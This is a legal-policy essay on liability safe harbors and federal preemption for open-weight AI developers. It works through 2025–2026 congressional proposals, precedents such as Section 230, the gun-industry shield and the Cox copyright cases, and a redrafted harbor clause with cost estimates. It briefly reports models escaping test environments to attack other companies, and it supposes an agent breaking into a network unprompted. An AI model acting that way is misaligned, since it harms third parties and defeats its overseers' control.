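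The draft would bar states for three years from placing new duties on how developers train, evaluate or release models in four areas: pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health. State laws of general applicability would remain in force, and the draft's opening findings list common law among them, so the clinics could still sue. Another section also implies that common-law cases about AI would continue, because it lists what courts should consider in them.

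One clause preserves general laws only if they don't impose obligations on developers concerning training, evaluation or release. The lab could argue that negligence law imposes such an obligation by requiring care in publishing weights. But a second clause preserves general laws without this condition, as long as they don't target AI developers. Malware is outside the four areas anyway. A sentence expressly preserving common-law claims would have been safer.

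Ball's draft also directly addresses open weights. A court should consider how the developer distributed the model and whether anyone had "material control," meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct the system in the situation that caused the harm. The lab had neither once the stranger had a copy. If this lowered the clinics' chance of winning from 30% to 25%, it would reduce the lab's expected loss by $2 million. However, the draft creates no defense or presumption, and the clinics could reply that the lab chose to give up control when it released the weights.

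Anyone who fine-tunes a model becomes the developer of the new version, though this doesn't release the original developer. Most of the draft's transparency duties wouldn't apply to a small lab that only publishes weights. One duty applies to developers with at least 25 million monthly users, but the draft counts only people who log in or send requests to the developer's own system, not those who download the weights.

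### The moratorium and the White House's recommendations

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models and systems. The proposal included no federal safety rules in exchange. Negotiators shortened the moratorium to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

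The House version exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, so the clinics could probably still have sued for negligence. It would probably have blocked a state law creating special liability for AI developers.

In December 2025, President Trump renewed his push to preempt state AI laws with an executive order. It told the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court and White House advisers to recommend federal legislation that would override them. An executive order can't abolish negligence claims by itself, so developers' liability for negligence stayed the same.

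The White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress included barring states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. This could help open-weight developers more than any of the conditional safe harbors, because misuse by third parties is a large part of their risk and they would not have to meet any conditions.

Its value would depend on what "penalize" means. The clinics could continue their suit for compensation if the word covers only fines, but the lab would owe them nothing if it covers any liability. The White House also recommended letting states enforce general laws against developers, which favors the narrower reading. Neither reading would help the developer behind the medication app, because asking the app for a dose didn't break any law.

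### Blackburn's draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft that same week that would greatly increase developers' liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that people could sue developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. The harms covered include property damage, financial loss and psychological anguish. The draft has an overall savings clause for general law, including common law, but some sections would override conflicting state laws.

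Strict liability might double the lab's expected liability to $24 million, as in the certification example. The draft would also bar enforcement of contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. A disclaimer copied from a free-software license might no longer protect the lab, even against claims by people who had downloaded the model.

In many states, a person who claims that a product was defectively designed must show that a safer design was possible. This is difficult with open-weight models, because no known safeguard reliably withstands a determined attacker. Under Blackburn's draft, claimants would not have to show this if the design was "manifestly unreasonable." A court might find that a highly capable model published without safeguards meets that standard.

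A deployer that substantially modifies a product would have the same liability as a developer, and each party that contributed to the harm could owe the full amount. If a court found that the model's developer had contributed to the patient's death, and the startup behind the medication app couldn't pay the family in full, the family could collect the rest from the developer, as it could from a commercial developer in the European Union.

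Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when Barnes & Thornburg described it on March 20.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined preemption with federal duties. For three years, it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. General laws would have survived, so the clinics could still have sued for negligence.

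The Future of Privacy Forum notes that states could also have kept regulating the distribution and use of AI. Publishing weights is a form of distribution, so a state might have been able to require a test before a lab uploaded its weights, but not to require the lab to filter dangerous material out of the training data, although filtering is the more durable safeguard. The Forum expected the boundary between development and deployment to be hard to draw.

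In exchange, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, the transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years. This seems sensible because, if Congress had let the duties lapse, the states would have recovered their powers at about the same time, and developers would not have kept preemption without the duties.

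Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor on state laws into a federal ceiling. The trade association NetChoice generally supported the effort but objected to the auditing rules.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft with a narrower bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would stop states from placing new catastrophic-risk duties on developers for disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. This preemption has no expiry date.

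The bill doesn't mention common law, and it displaces any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement," wording that is closer to the medical device statute than to the boating statute. But it preserves generally applicable requirements that don't target AI developers, and negligence law fits that description well. The clinics' complaint is also outside all three areas, because they object to the release itself.

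A harder case would arise if a family lost someone in a biological attack and sued the developer for not warning the public about its model. The developer could respond that states can no longer require it to disclose catastrophic risks. I think that argument would fail because the duty to warn is part of general tort law, but the family might spend years litigating it.

The bill would give injured people no new claim. Only the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could enforce its transparency and audit rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

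The bill would give immunity to the organizations that evaluate models rather than to developers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator. If a catastrophe followed, people could sue the evaluator only for death or serious injury, and only under rules on willful misconduct, proof and discovery much like those in the PREP Act.

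The FRONTIER Act's arrangement solves part of the certifier's problem described earlier, in which a $400,000 fee came with an $800,000 expected loss, because the evaluator's expected loss from catastrophes would be close to zero. The developer would remain liable, so it would still have a financial reason to be careful after passing an assessment. The original version of California's SB 813 would have protected the certified developer instead. The FRONTIER Act's approach is considerably better for victims, since a company with billions in revenue can usually pay more than the firm that checked its work.

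### An open release under the FRONTIER Act

The act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and releasing a model's weights may count as a "substantial modification." A company that had offered a model only through its own servers might therefore have to publish a new report, including any new risk assessments, by the time it uploaded the weights. SB 3444 is weaker on this point because a developer could try to rely on its evaluation of the closed model.

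The incident-reporting rule is poorly suited to open-weight models. A developer must report any "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours of learning about it. If a lab's license prohibited users from removing safeguards, every copy without them that the lab noticed online might be a reportable incident. None would be reportable if the license allowed any modification. The rule could therefore give labs a reason to drop license terms that discourage misuse.

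The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would normally cover fine-tuned versions and models later trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them, so someone who had already downloaded the weights and worked independently could keep using the model.

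Officials could raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it. If training methods keep improving as quickly as Ho and colleagues estimated, developers could train a dangerous open model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and only Congress could extend the act to cover it.

### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

Senators were discussing a different bargain in September 2026. It would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

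The senators called the obligation a "duty of care," which in negligence law is a duty to the people who might get hurt. Here, a developer might owe the duty only to the government. If Congress let only the government enforce it, and wrote the override broadly enough to cover negligence, the clinics would be worse off than they are now even though the lab would have more duties.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, wrote to Senate leaders on September 16. They asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government and for a federal floor that states could exceed.

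A month later, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would preempt state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. The Commerce Department would need a court order to block a model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the wording would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

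This provision probably wouldn't end the clinics' suit, because suspending a model is different from awarding damages. It would matter more before anyone was hurt. Suppose a whistleblower revealed on June 1 that a model could help make a biological weapon, and the lab planned to publish the weights on June 10. Under current law, a state attorney general can at least ask a state court to stop the release. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. If it succeeded on June 20, the order would still be useful against a closed model, but people would already have copies of an open one.

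Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the bill would probably make such orders harder to get than they are under existing law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

### New liability for AI agents

Other members of Congress wanted to make developers liable for more of the harm their models cause, after a summer in which some models escaped their test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Chris Murphy (D-Connecticut) introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). In October, Trahan released a draft bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for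 third parties to sue developers when the developers' agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

Suppose a logistics company downloads the lab's weights and runs the model as an agent. While searching for a supplier's records, the agent breaks into the clinics' network without being told to and causes the same $40 million loss. This seems much closer to what the sponsors of both proposals have in mind than the original attack on the clinics, in which a criminal used a model to write malware.

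Unlike a closed developer, the lab couldn't have stopped the agent once it was running. The logistics company chose which tools the agent could use and which networks it could reach. A fair statute would probably assign much of the loss to that company, and Ball's test of material control would support a court in doing the same. But if the company had no money, the clinics would still seek compensation from the lab.

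### The SAFE AI Act and permission to publish

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. The outline proposes civil penalties, emergency powers and "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed in early December.

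Critics' claim that the act would require permission to publish weights more accurately describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. That bill would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators working inside AI companies would test models before deployment, models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

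If the government does nothing, a lab under a licensing system must keep its weights private, but a lab under a power to block can publish once it has met the standards. In practice, this legal difference may matter little for an open-weight lab. If it can't publish before the evaluators finish, a slow evaluation delays the release just as a slow license would. A closed developer would also have to wait, but officials could be quicker with its model because the developer can withdraw it.

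The critics also say that developers would have to answer for fine-tuned versions. Hashim and colleagues report that developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Whether this covers an altered copy depends on whether a model that a stranger has retrained still counts as the lab's model, and on whose intentions determine what is "unintended." If the user's intentions count, the clinics would have no claim, because the criminal intended the malware attack. If the developer's intentions count, nearly all misuse would be "unintended," including this attack. The critics' reading is therefore possible, but it requires at least that the retrained model still count as the lab's.

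The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, a lab could still publish weights in August 2028 without meeting the new standards.

### Which way Congress is moving

| Proposal | Effect on private suits | Main consequence for open-weight developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
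| Moratorium on state AI laws | General negligence claims probably survive; special state liability for AI does not | Fewer state duties, with no federal ones in return | Removed by the Senate in July 2025 |
| White House recommendations | Might bar claims over third parties' crimes | Potentially the broadest relief for misuse | Sent to Congress in March 2026 |
| Blackburn's draft | Adds negligence, strict liability and warranty claims | License disclaimers may fail | Discussion draft |
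| Great American AI Act | General claims survive | States could still regulate distribution | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | General claims probably survive; no new ones | Publishing weights may require a new risk report | Trahan has since revised it |
| Anthropic's draft | Damages claims probably survive | Harder to stop a release in advance | Anthropic is revising it |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Creates civil liability for hacking by agents | Liability for agents the developer can't monitor | Introduced |
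| CLAIM Act | Makes suits over agents easier | Liability for agents the developer can't monitor | Draft |
| MONITOR Act | State claims survive if stronger than federal law | Approval needed before release | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Adds liability for models' unintended actions | Testing before release, and a possible block | Discussion draft |

Congress is moving away from preemption. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Her version still has no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues report that neither her version nor the SAFE and MONITOR Acts would preempt stronger state laws. A year and a half earlier, the main federal proposal was to suspend state AI laws for a decade.

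It is less certain that Congress is moving toward new liability. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes the technology governance expert Nuala O'Connor, who sees bipartisan support for independent testing and public reporting. Bipartisan support for letting more people sue developers is harder to demonstrate, although Hawley and Blackburn are both Republicans. All of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January 2027, when Democrats take control. President Trump could still veto any bill the new Congress passes.

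New federal liability would also make state safe harbors less valuable. Suppose Ohio passed H.B. 628 and its presumption cut the lab's expected negligence liability from $12 million to $1 million. If Congress then gave the clinics a federal claim worth $24 million, Ohio's presumption would not apply to that claim unless Congress said so. The certificate the lab had paid for would protect it only from the smaller state claim.

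## How conditional harbors can become blanket shields

A conditional safe harbor should protect only the developers who meet its conditions, but critics expect it to end up protecting nearly all of them. Anthropic's complaint about SB 3444, which Fortune (2026) reported, was of this kind. The objection combines five claims:

1. Developers can meet the conditions cheaply on paper.
2. Nobody checks whether they did what they wrote.
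3. Courts dismiss lawsuits before claimants can get evidence that a developer broke the conditions.
4. Courts read the protection broadly and its exceptions narrowly.
5. The standards go out of date but the protection stays.

Some of these could be true of a particular law and others false. Whether a paper condition changes what a developer does depends mostly on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a safety protocol costs the lab $20,000 to write and another $100,000 to carry out, and the lab sees a 2% chance of a lawsuit like the clinics'. Leaving legal fees aside, its expected liability is 2% of $12 million, or $240,000. If a judge asks only whether the protocol exists, the lab can save $240,000 by spending $20,000, and a careless lab will do so as readily as a careful one. The lab has a financial reason to run the tests only if skipping them would cost it the harbor in at least 42% of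 lawsuits, since 42% of $240,000 is about $100,000. (A jury would probably be harsher on a lab that had skipped its own tests, so the real figure may be lower.)

Three older American laws offer some evidence about how often courts let a defendant get away with this.

### Section 230

In April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone used an America Online bulletin board to advertise T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. The advertisement was a prank on Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man, and told buyers to call "Ken" at his home number. Zeran complained to AOL repeatedly, but more advertisements appeared, and by the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for taking too long to remove the messages.

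Section 230 bars anyone from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of what someone else posts. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Zeran argued that AOL could still be liable as a distributor because it knew about the messages about him, just as a bookseller can be liable for selling a book it knows is defamatory. Chief Judge Wilkinson, writing for a federal appeals court, rejected this argument. He reasoned that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so the immunity covered AOL even after Zeran had complained.

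The ruling supports the claims about broad reading and early dismissal. AOL won on the pleadings, before Zeran could find out what its staff had done with his complaints. Other courts followed *Zeran*. According to the Florida Supreme Court's *Doe v. AOL*, a Florida judge dismissed a later suit against AOL with prejudice, so the plaintiff could not refile it, and a state appeals court found the dismissal consistent with *Zeran*.

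AOL had raised Section 230 as an affirmative defense, so it had the burden of proof. That didn't help Zeran, because he had already alleged that an unknown person wrote the messages, and AOL had little else to prove. Putting the burden on the defendant helps claimants only if the defendant has to prove something difficult.

One purpose of Section 230 was to encourage online services to screen out offensive material, but a service that screened nothing got the same immunity as one that tried hard. Congress could have required more. Because Section 230 set so few conditions to begin with, it is poor evidence that conditions weaken over time.

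Wilkinson's reasons for reading the law broadly also apply only partly to open weights. He thought a service with millions of users couldn't investigate every complaint and would delete lawful speech to avoid liability. A lab releases a few models a year and can choose the date, so it has time to test each one. But unlike AOL, which could delete messages, the lab can't recall the weights once they are out.

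Courts have also limited Section 230. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* reports that claimants have done better when they accuse a service of failing to warn them or breaking a promise, while claims about flawed product design have had mixed results. The immunity doesn't cover content a service develops itself. Crowell & Moring's *Section 230 Reform* warns that courts may therefore refuse to apply it to material a generative model creates, so it might not protect an open-weight developer.

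The claim about aging fits Section 230 well. Wilkinson was writing when about 40 million people used the internet, and the law turned 30 in February 2026. Daily Journal's *The law that built the internet and continues to test the courts* (2026) reports that legal scholars think it has gone from protecting new platforms to serving dominant companies, while attempts at reform keep stalling.

### The gun industry's shield

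Gun manufacturers resemble open-weight developers more closely than AOL did. They sell a lawful product, lose control of it, and face lawsuits when a stranger uses it to commit a crime. After cities and shooting victims filed many such suits, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in 2005, which bars most of them.

Senators disagreed at the time about how much the bill would protect the gun industry. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) quotes Dianne Feinstein, who said the bill would give the industry "blanket immunity," and its sponsor Larry Craig, who said it was "not a gun industry immunity bill." Craig could point to several exceptions. For example, people can still sue over defective guns and broken warranties. They can also sue a company that knowingly violated a law on the sale or marketing of guns, if the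 violation was a proximate cause of their injuries.

Courts have disagreed about how much this last exception covers. One federal appeals court held that New York's criminal nuisance law was too general to count, and another rejected California's nuisance law, but an Indiana court accepted a nuisance claim. In 2019, Connecticut's highest court read the exception broadly enough to let families of the Sandy Hook school shooting victims sue under the state's unfair trade practices law over rifle advertising that they alleged had promoted illegal violence. The families settled with Remington for $73 million in 2022.

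The Supreme Court first interpreted the exception in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico had accused American gun companies of knowingly supplying dealers who sold to traffickers. Because the act barred ordinary claims over criminal misuse, Mexico argued that the companies had aided and abetted the dealers' crimes. The Court unanimously rejected this argument. Mexico had not identified any specific criminal transactions that the companies assisted, and its own complaint alleged that they sold to honest and dishonest dealers on the same terms, which the Court considered indifference rather than assistance. The suit therefore remained subject to what Justice Kagan called the act's "general bar" (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*).

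The case ended on a motion to dismiss. Company records might have helped Mexico identify particular sales, but it couldn't demand those records unless its complaint survived that motion. Critics of AI safe harbors describe the same problem. It's unclear whether the records would have changed the result, because the Court also objected to Mexico's theory that failing to control dealers amounts to helping them.

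An exception like this would almost never apply to an open release. Suppose Congress protected AI developers from suits over criminal misuse unless they had knowingly assisted the crime. The lab offered its weights to everyone on the same terms and never knew who the criminal was, so the clinics would lose even if the lab had done no testing. The Texas provision on misuse by another person raises a similar problem, although it applies only to suits by the attorney general.

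The Senate had considered a better exception for such cases, an amendment by Senator Carl Levin that would have let people sue gun companies whose recklessness or gross negligence was a proximate cause of death or injury. Earlier versions of the legislation included it, but the final act did not. The amendment would at least have given Mexico another argument, since its complaint accused the companies of using "reckless and corrupt" sales channels.

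Members of Congress have introduced bills to repeal all or part of the gun industry's shield in every Congress since 2013, without success. But the shield's exception depends partly on state law, which states can change. After the Connecticut ruling, California and New Jersey passed laws placing new duties on gun companies. States could do the same for AI developers if a federal AI shield made an exception for violations of state law and Congress hadn't preempted those laws.

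### How Cox lost its protection

Congress created a conditional safe harbor in Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998 to protect internet companies from liability for their customers' copyright infringement. To qualify, a company must have adopted and "reasonably implemented" a policy of terminating repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances.

Cox Communications, an internet provider with about 4.5 million subscribers, had a policy on paper for handling complaints about subscribers. According to the Fourth Circuit's decision in *BMG Rights Management v. Cox Communications* (2018), Cox ignored the first complaint about a subscriber, then sent warnings, then temporarily suspended service, and considered termination only after the thirteenth complaint. It reset the count every six months.

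Staff emails showed that Cox did not follow even this policy. Until September 2012, it reconnected every subscriber it had terminated for infringement. The manager in charge called this an "unwritten semi-policy" and wrote that it let Cox "collect a few extra weeks of payments." Cox then more or less stopped terminating subscribers. Over the next two years it issued more than 500,000 warnings and temporary suspensions but only 21 terminations, at least 17 of which were for unpaid bills or excessive bandwidth use. When one subscriber ignored a final warning, a manager kept the account open and noted that the customer paid over $400 a month.

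Cox argued that the emails concerned only four cases and that occasional lapses were forgivable. But Cox had the burden of proof, and it couldn't produce a single case in which it had followed through after a final warning. The judge rejected the defense before trial, after extensive discovery, and the appeals court agreed. The emails that discredited Cox's paper policy were the kind of evidence that an early dismissal would have kept from the claimant.

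Challenging Cox's claim to the safe harbor was expensive. BMG, a music publisher, hired a company that sent Cox millions of infringement notices. BMG sued in 2014, and an appeals court ruled in its favor on the safe harbor in 2018. The trial judge had awarded BMG more than $8 million in lawyers' fees, but the same appeals court vacated that award and ordered a new trial because the judge had misinstructed the jury about what Cox needed to know to be liable. A family suing over a medication app probably couldn't afford a case like this.

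The judges in the Cox case wanted to give companies flexibility in designing their policies, and objected mainly that Cox hadn't enforced its own. Under that approach, an AI developer could qualify for protection by writing a very weak safety protocol and following it faithfully. SB 3444 let developers set their own thresholds, so it would have had this problem even if a court had checked compliance as carefully as the Cox court did.

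### When nobody needs the harbor

Other music companies sued Cox in 2018, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. The Supreme Court threw out that verdict on March 25, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a company is now liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it, and that knowing some customers infringe is not enough.

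Cox had lost its safe harbor but won without it. Sony objected that this view would leave Section 512 with no effect, because internet providers would have no liability to escape. The Court replied that the statute creates defenses, not liability. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but wrote that the majority's reasoning "dismantles" the incentives Congress had created, according to Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026).

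Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, disagree. They argue that Congress meant Section 512 as a floor, so that companies that met its conditions were safe and ordinary law decided the liability of the rest. The statute expressly provides that failing to qualify doesn't count against a company's other defenses. Their reading of the statute seems right, but it doesn't answer Sotomayor's practical point that once an internet provider no longer fears lawsuits, it has little reason to pay for a termination policy.

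Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* (2026) said the ruling makes copyright owners' cases harder but does not give companies true immunity. The Congressional Research Service expects it to make suits against AI companies over their users' infringement harder to win. A lab that published weights without promoting piracy would therefore have a good defense if strangers used the weights to copy songs, but not if the lab itself had infringed copyright in training.

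A harbor's conditions can stop mattering even if no court interprets the harbor broadly. This could happen to an AI harbor if courts decided that a third party's changes to a model always break the chain of causation between the developer and the harm.

### What explains the different outcomes

| | Section 230 | Gun-industry shield | Section 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defendant must do | Very little | Avoid knowingly violating laws on gun sales and marketing | Adopt a termination policy and carry it out |
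| Who must supply the decisive facts | Defendant, though they are often undisputed | Claimant | Defendant |
| When the main case was decided | On the pleadings | On a motion to dismiss | After discovery |
| Result | AOL won | Gun companies won | Cox lost the harbor, but later escaped liability in another case |

The biggest difference is probably that Section 512 made protection depend on the company's own conduct and required the company to prove that conduct. The court couldn't decide from the complaint alone whether Cox had "reasonably implemented" its policy. The judges also had no trouble applying the wording to users of BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that didn't exist when Congress wrote the law.

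These cases suggest that the critics' prediction is too sweeping. Courts can enforce a condition if the statute contains one. The prediction fits better where the statute protects a whole industry and leaves claimants to prove an exception. But a few famous cases can't establish how harbors behave in general, especially when one concerns speech and another concerns guns.

An open-weight developer also couldn't meet a condition just like Cox's, because it has no accounts to terminate. A site that hosts weights could close the account of someone who repeatedly uploads dangerous models, but an equivalent condition for the developer would have to cover what it did before release.

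### Would the lawsuits have failed anyway?

Defenders of safe harbors can reply, with some justification, that victims lose little if their suits were going to fail. Opponents of the gun shield counted only 57 suits involving the industry among 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003. They meant to show that the industry was exaggerating its legal costs, but the figure also suggests that few people were using the right to sue that Congress took away. Brannon and Holmes (2024) note in *Section 230* that the First Amendment might block some of the claims that Section 230 blocks, though it would probably block fewer.

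But some of the barred suits would have been valuable. If courts had read the exception in the gun industry's liability shield more narrowly, the Sandy Hook families might never have received their $73 million settlement.

The reply also weakens the case for offering a harbor, because a harbor that costs victims almost nothing can't also give developers a strong reason to be careful. Suppose the clinics had only a 2% chance of winning their $40 million. A harbor would then cost them an expected $800,000 instead of $12 million. But if the lab had a 2% chance of being sued, qualifying would save it an expected $76,000, even counting the $3 million it would otherwise spend on a trial, so it wouldn't run $100,000 worth of tests to qualify.

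### Testing that lawsuits would discourage

Liability can discourage companies from looking for danger. Before Section 230, a New York court held the online service Prodigy to the strict standard for publishers, partly because Prodigy screened its users' messages. A service that screened nothing might have been safer from liability. Wilkinson worried that holding companies liable after notice would have the same effect, because every investigation would give a company more knowledge that could be used against it.

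Under a recklessness standard, an open-weight developer that tests its model carefully risks producing evidence against itself. A safe harbor for developers that test and stay below a set limit would reduce that risk. It could also lead them to publish the results before anyone is hurt.

This is a good argument for a harbor that requires testing, but not for one like Section 230, which protected services whether or not they screened content. Even Cox's half-hearted system sent subscribers many warnings, and Cox had reason to build it partly because the statute required a policy. It is less clear whether the warnings stopped much piracy.

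### Drafting against each failure

The developer should have to prove that it met the conditions, and lose the harbor, as Cox did, if the records are missing. An open-weight lab would need to keep dated test results and a record of who approved the release, which is easy for a company but less natural for a group of volunteers.

A statute could prevent early dismissal by guaranteeing claimants limited discovery on compliance before a judge applies the harbor. They would get the test records and the emails about the release, and the rest of the case would be on hold. Because the weights are open, they could also rerun the tests on the published model to check the recorded results.

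Independent audits would make enforcement depend less on claimants as rich as BMG. An auditor who compared Cox's 500,000 warnings and suspensions with its 21 terminations would have noticed the problem without a lawsuit. For open-weight models, the audit has to happen before release and should also check whether the protocol is strict enough.

A developer should lose its protection if it was reckless or concealed a danger, and concealment should include deliberately not finding out about one. Cox deleted all the notices from BMG's agent without reading them, and the appeals court treated this as further evidence that Cox had not implemented its policy. A lab could do something similar by telling its staff to ignore outside researchers who report dangerous behavior. The rule should require the lab to read such reports and correct its own copy, but should not require it to recall the model.

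Limiting the harbor to certain types of harm, as Ohio's H.B. 628 would, prevents a developer from using a test for one danger as a defense against suits over another. The gun shield is similarly limited, barring suits over criminal misuse but not over defective guns. A harbor limited to criminal misuse would still be too broad for open-weight models, because criminal misuse covers most of what the developer might be sued for.

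Finally, the harbor should expire unless legislators renew it. Opponents of a permanent shield have to get a repeal through Congress, which they have failed to do with the gun industry's shield. An expiry date would require the industry to persuade Congress to renew its protection. A bipartisan California resolution is based on the same reasoning, according to the California Assembly. It supports a bill in Congress that would end Section 230 over two years, so that large technology companies have to take part in reforming it.

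Adding conditions to an existing immunity is harder. Public Knowledge's *Assessing Section 230 Reform Proposals in the 119th Congress* describes a December 2025 bill that would make part of Section 230's protection depend on a duty to prevent cyberstalking and abusive deepfakes. Public Knowledge objects to the bill's broad requirement that platforms remove flagged content within 48 hours. An open-weight developer couldn't meet such a requirement, though a site that hosts weights could.

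A safe harbor's expiry date should apply only to new releases, and each earlier release should keep its protection for a fixed period. This would avoid the uncertainty that SB 3444's expiry clause would have created for open releases.

### One clause rewritten

A weak harbor might read:

> A developer is not liable for harm caused by another person's use of its model if the developer published a safety protocol before releasing the model.

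The lab could satisfy this clause with a protocol it never followed. A judge could dismiss the clinics' suit after looking at the lab's website, and the protection would last forever. A stronger version might read:

> (a) A developer is not liable in negligence for a cyberattack that another person commits using its model if the developer proves that, before release, it tested a version without safeguards, the results were within the limit then in force, and an independent auditor confirmed them. (b) A court may not use (a) to dismiss a claim until the claimant has had 90 days to obtain the developer's records of the tests and the release decision. (c) Paragraph (a) does not protect a developer that was reckless, or that concealed or deliberately ignored evidence of the danger. (d) This section covers models released before January 1, 2031, and attacks within five years of each model's release.

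An agency would set the limit and could tighten it for later releases. A lab that published its weights in December 2030 would keep its defense until December 2035, even if legislators let the section expire. After that, ordinary negligence law would apply.

Suppose a small open-weight lab has $5 million in assets and a 2% chance of being sued. Without a safe harbor, a lawsuit would cost $3 million in legal fees, and the lab would have a 30% chance of losing its remaining $2 million. Its expected loss is therefore 2% of $3.6 million, or $72,000. If the lab could qualify for a weak safe harbor by spending $20,000 on a protocol, it could end a lawsuit for perhaps $100,000 in fees, which would lower its expected loss to $2,000. The lab would save $70,000 in expected losses for the $20,000 it spent.

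Under the stronger clause, the lab would need the $20,000 protocol, $100,000 of tests and perhaps a $60,000 audit. If somebody sued, limited discovery and a ruling on the defense might cost it $500,000, which is an expected cost of $10,000. The lab would spend $180,000 to save $62,000, so it would do without the harbor. A lab that could pay the clinics in full would save $290,000 and would probably use the harbor.

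The small lab could still publish its weights under ordinary negligence law, as it can today. But a harbor that only large companies can afford would give them an advantage over the universities and startups that open weights are supposed to help. If a public fund paid for the tests and the audit, the small lab would again spend $20,000, this time to save $62,000, and the public would get a tested model for $160,000.
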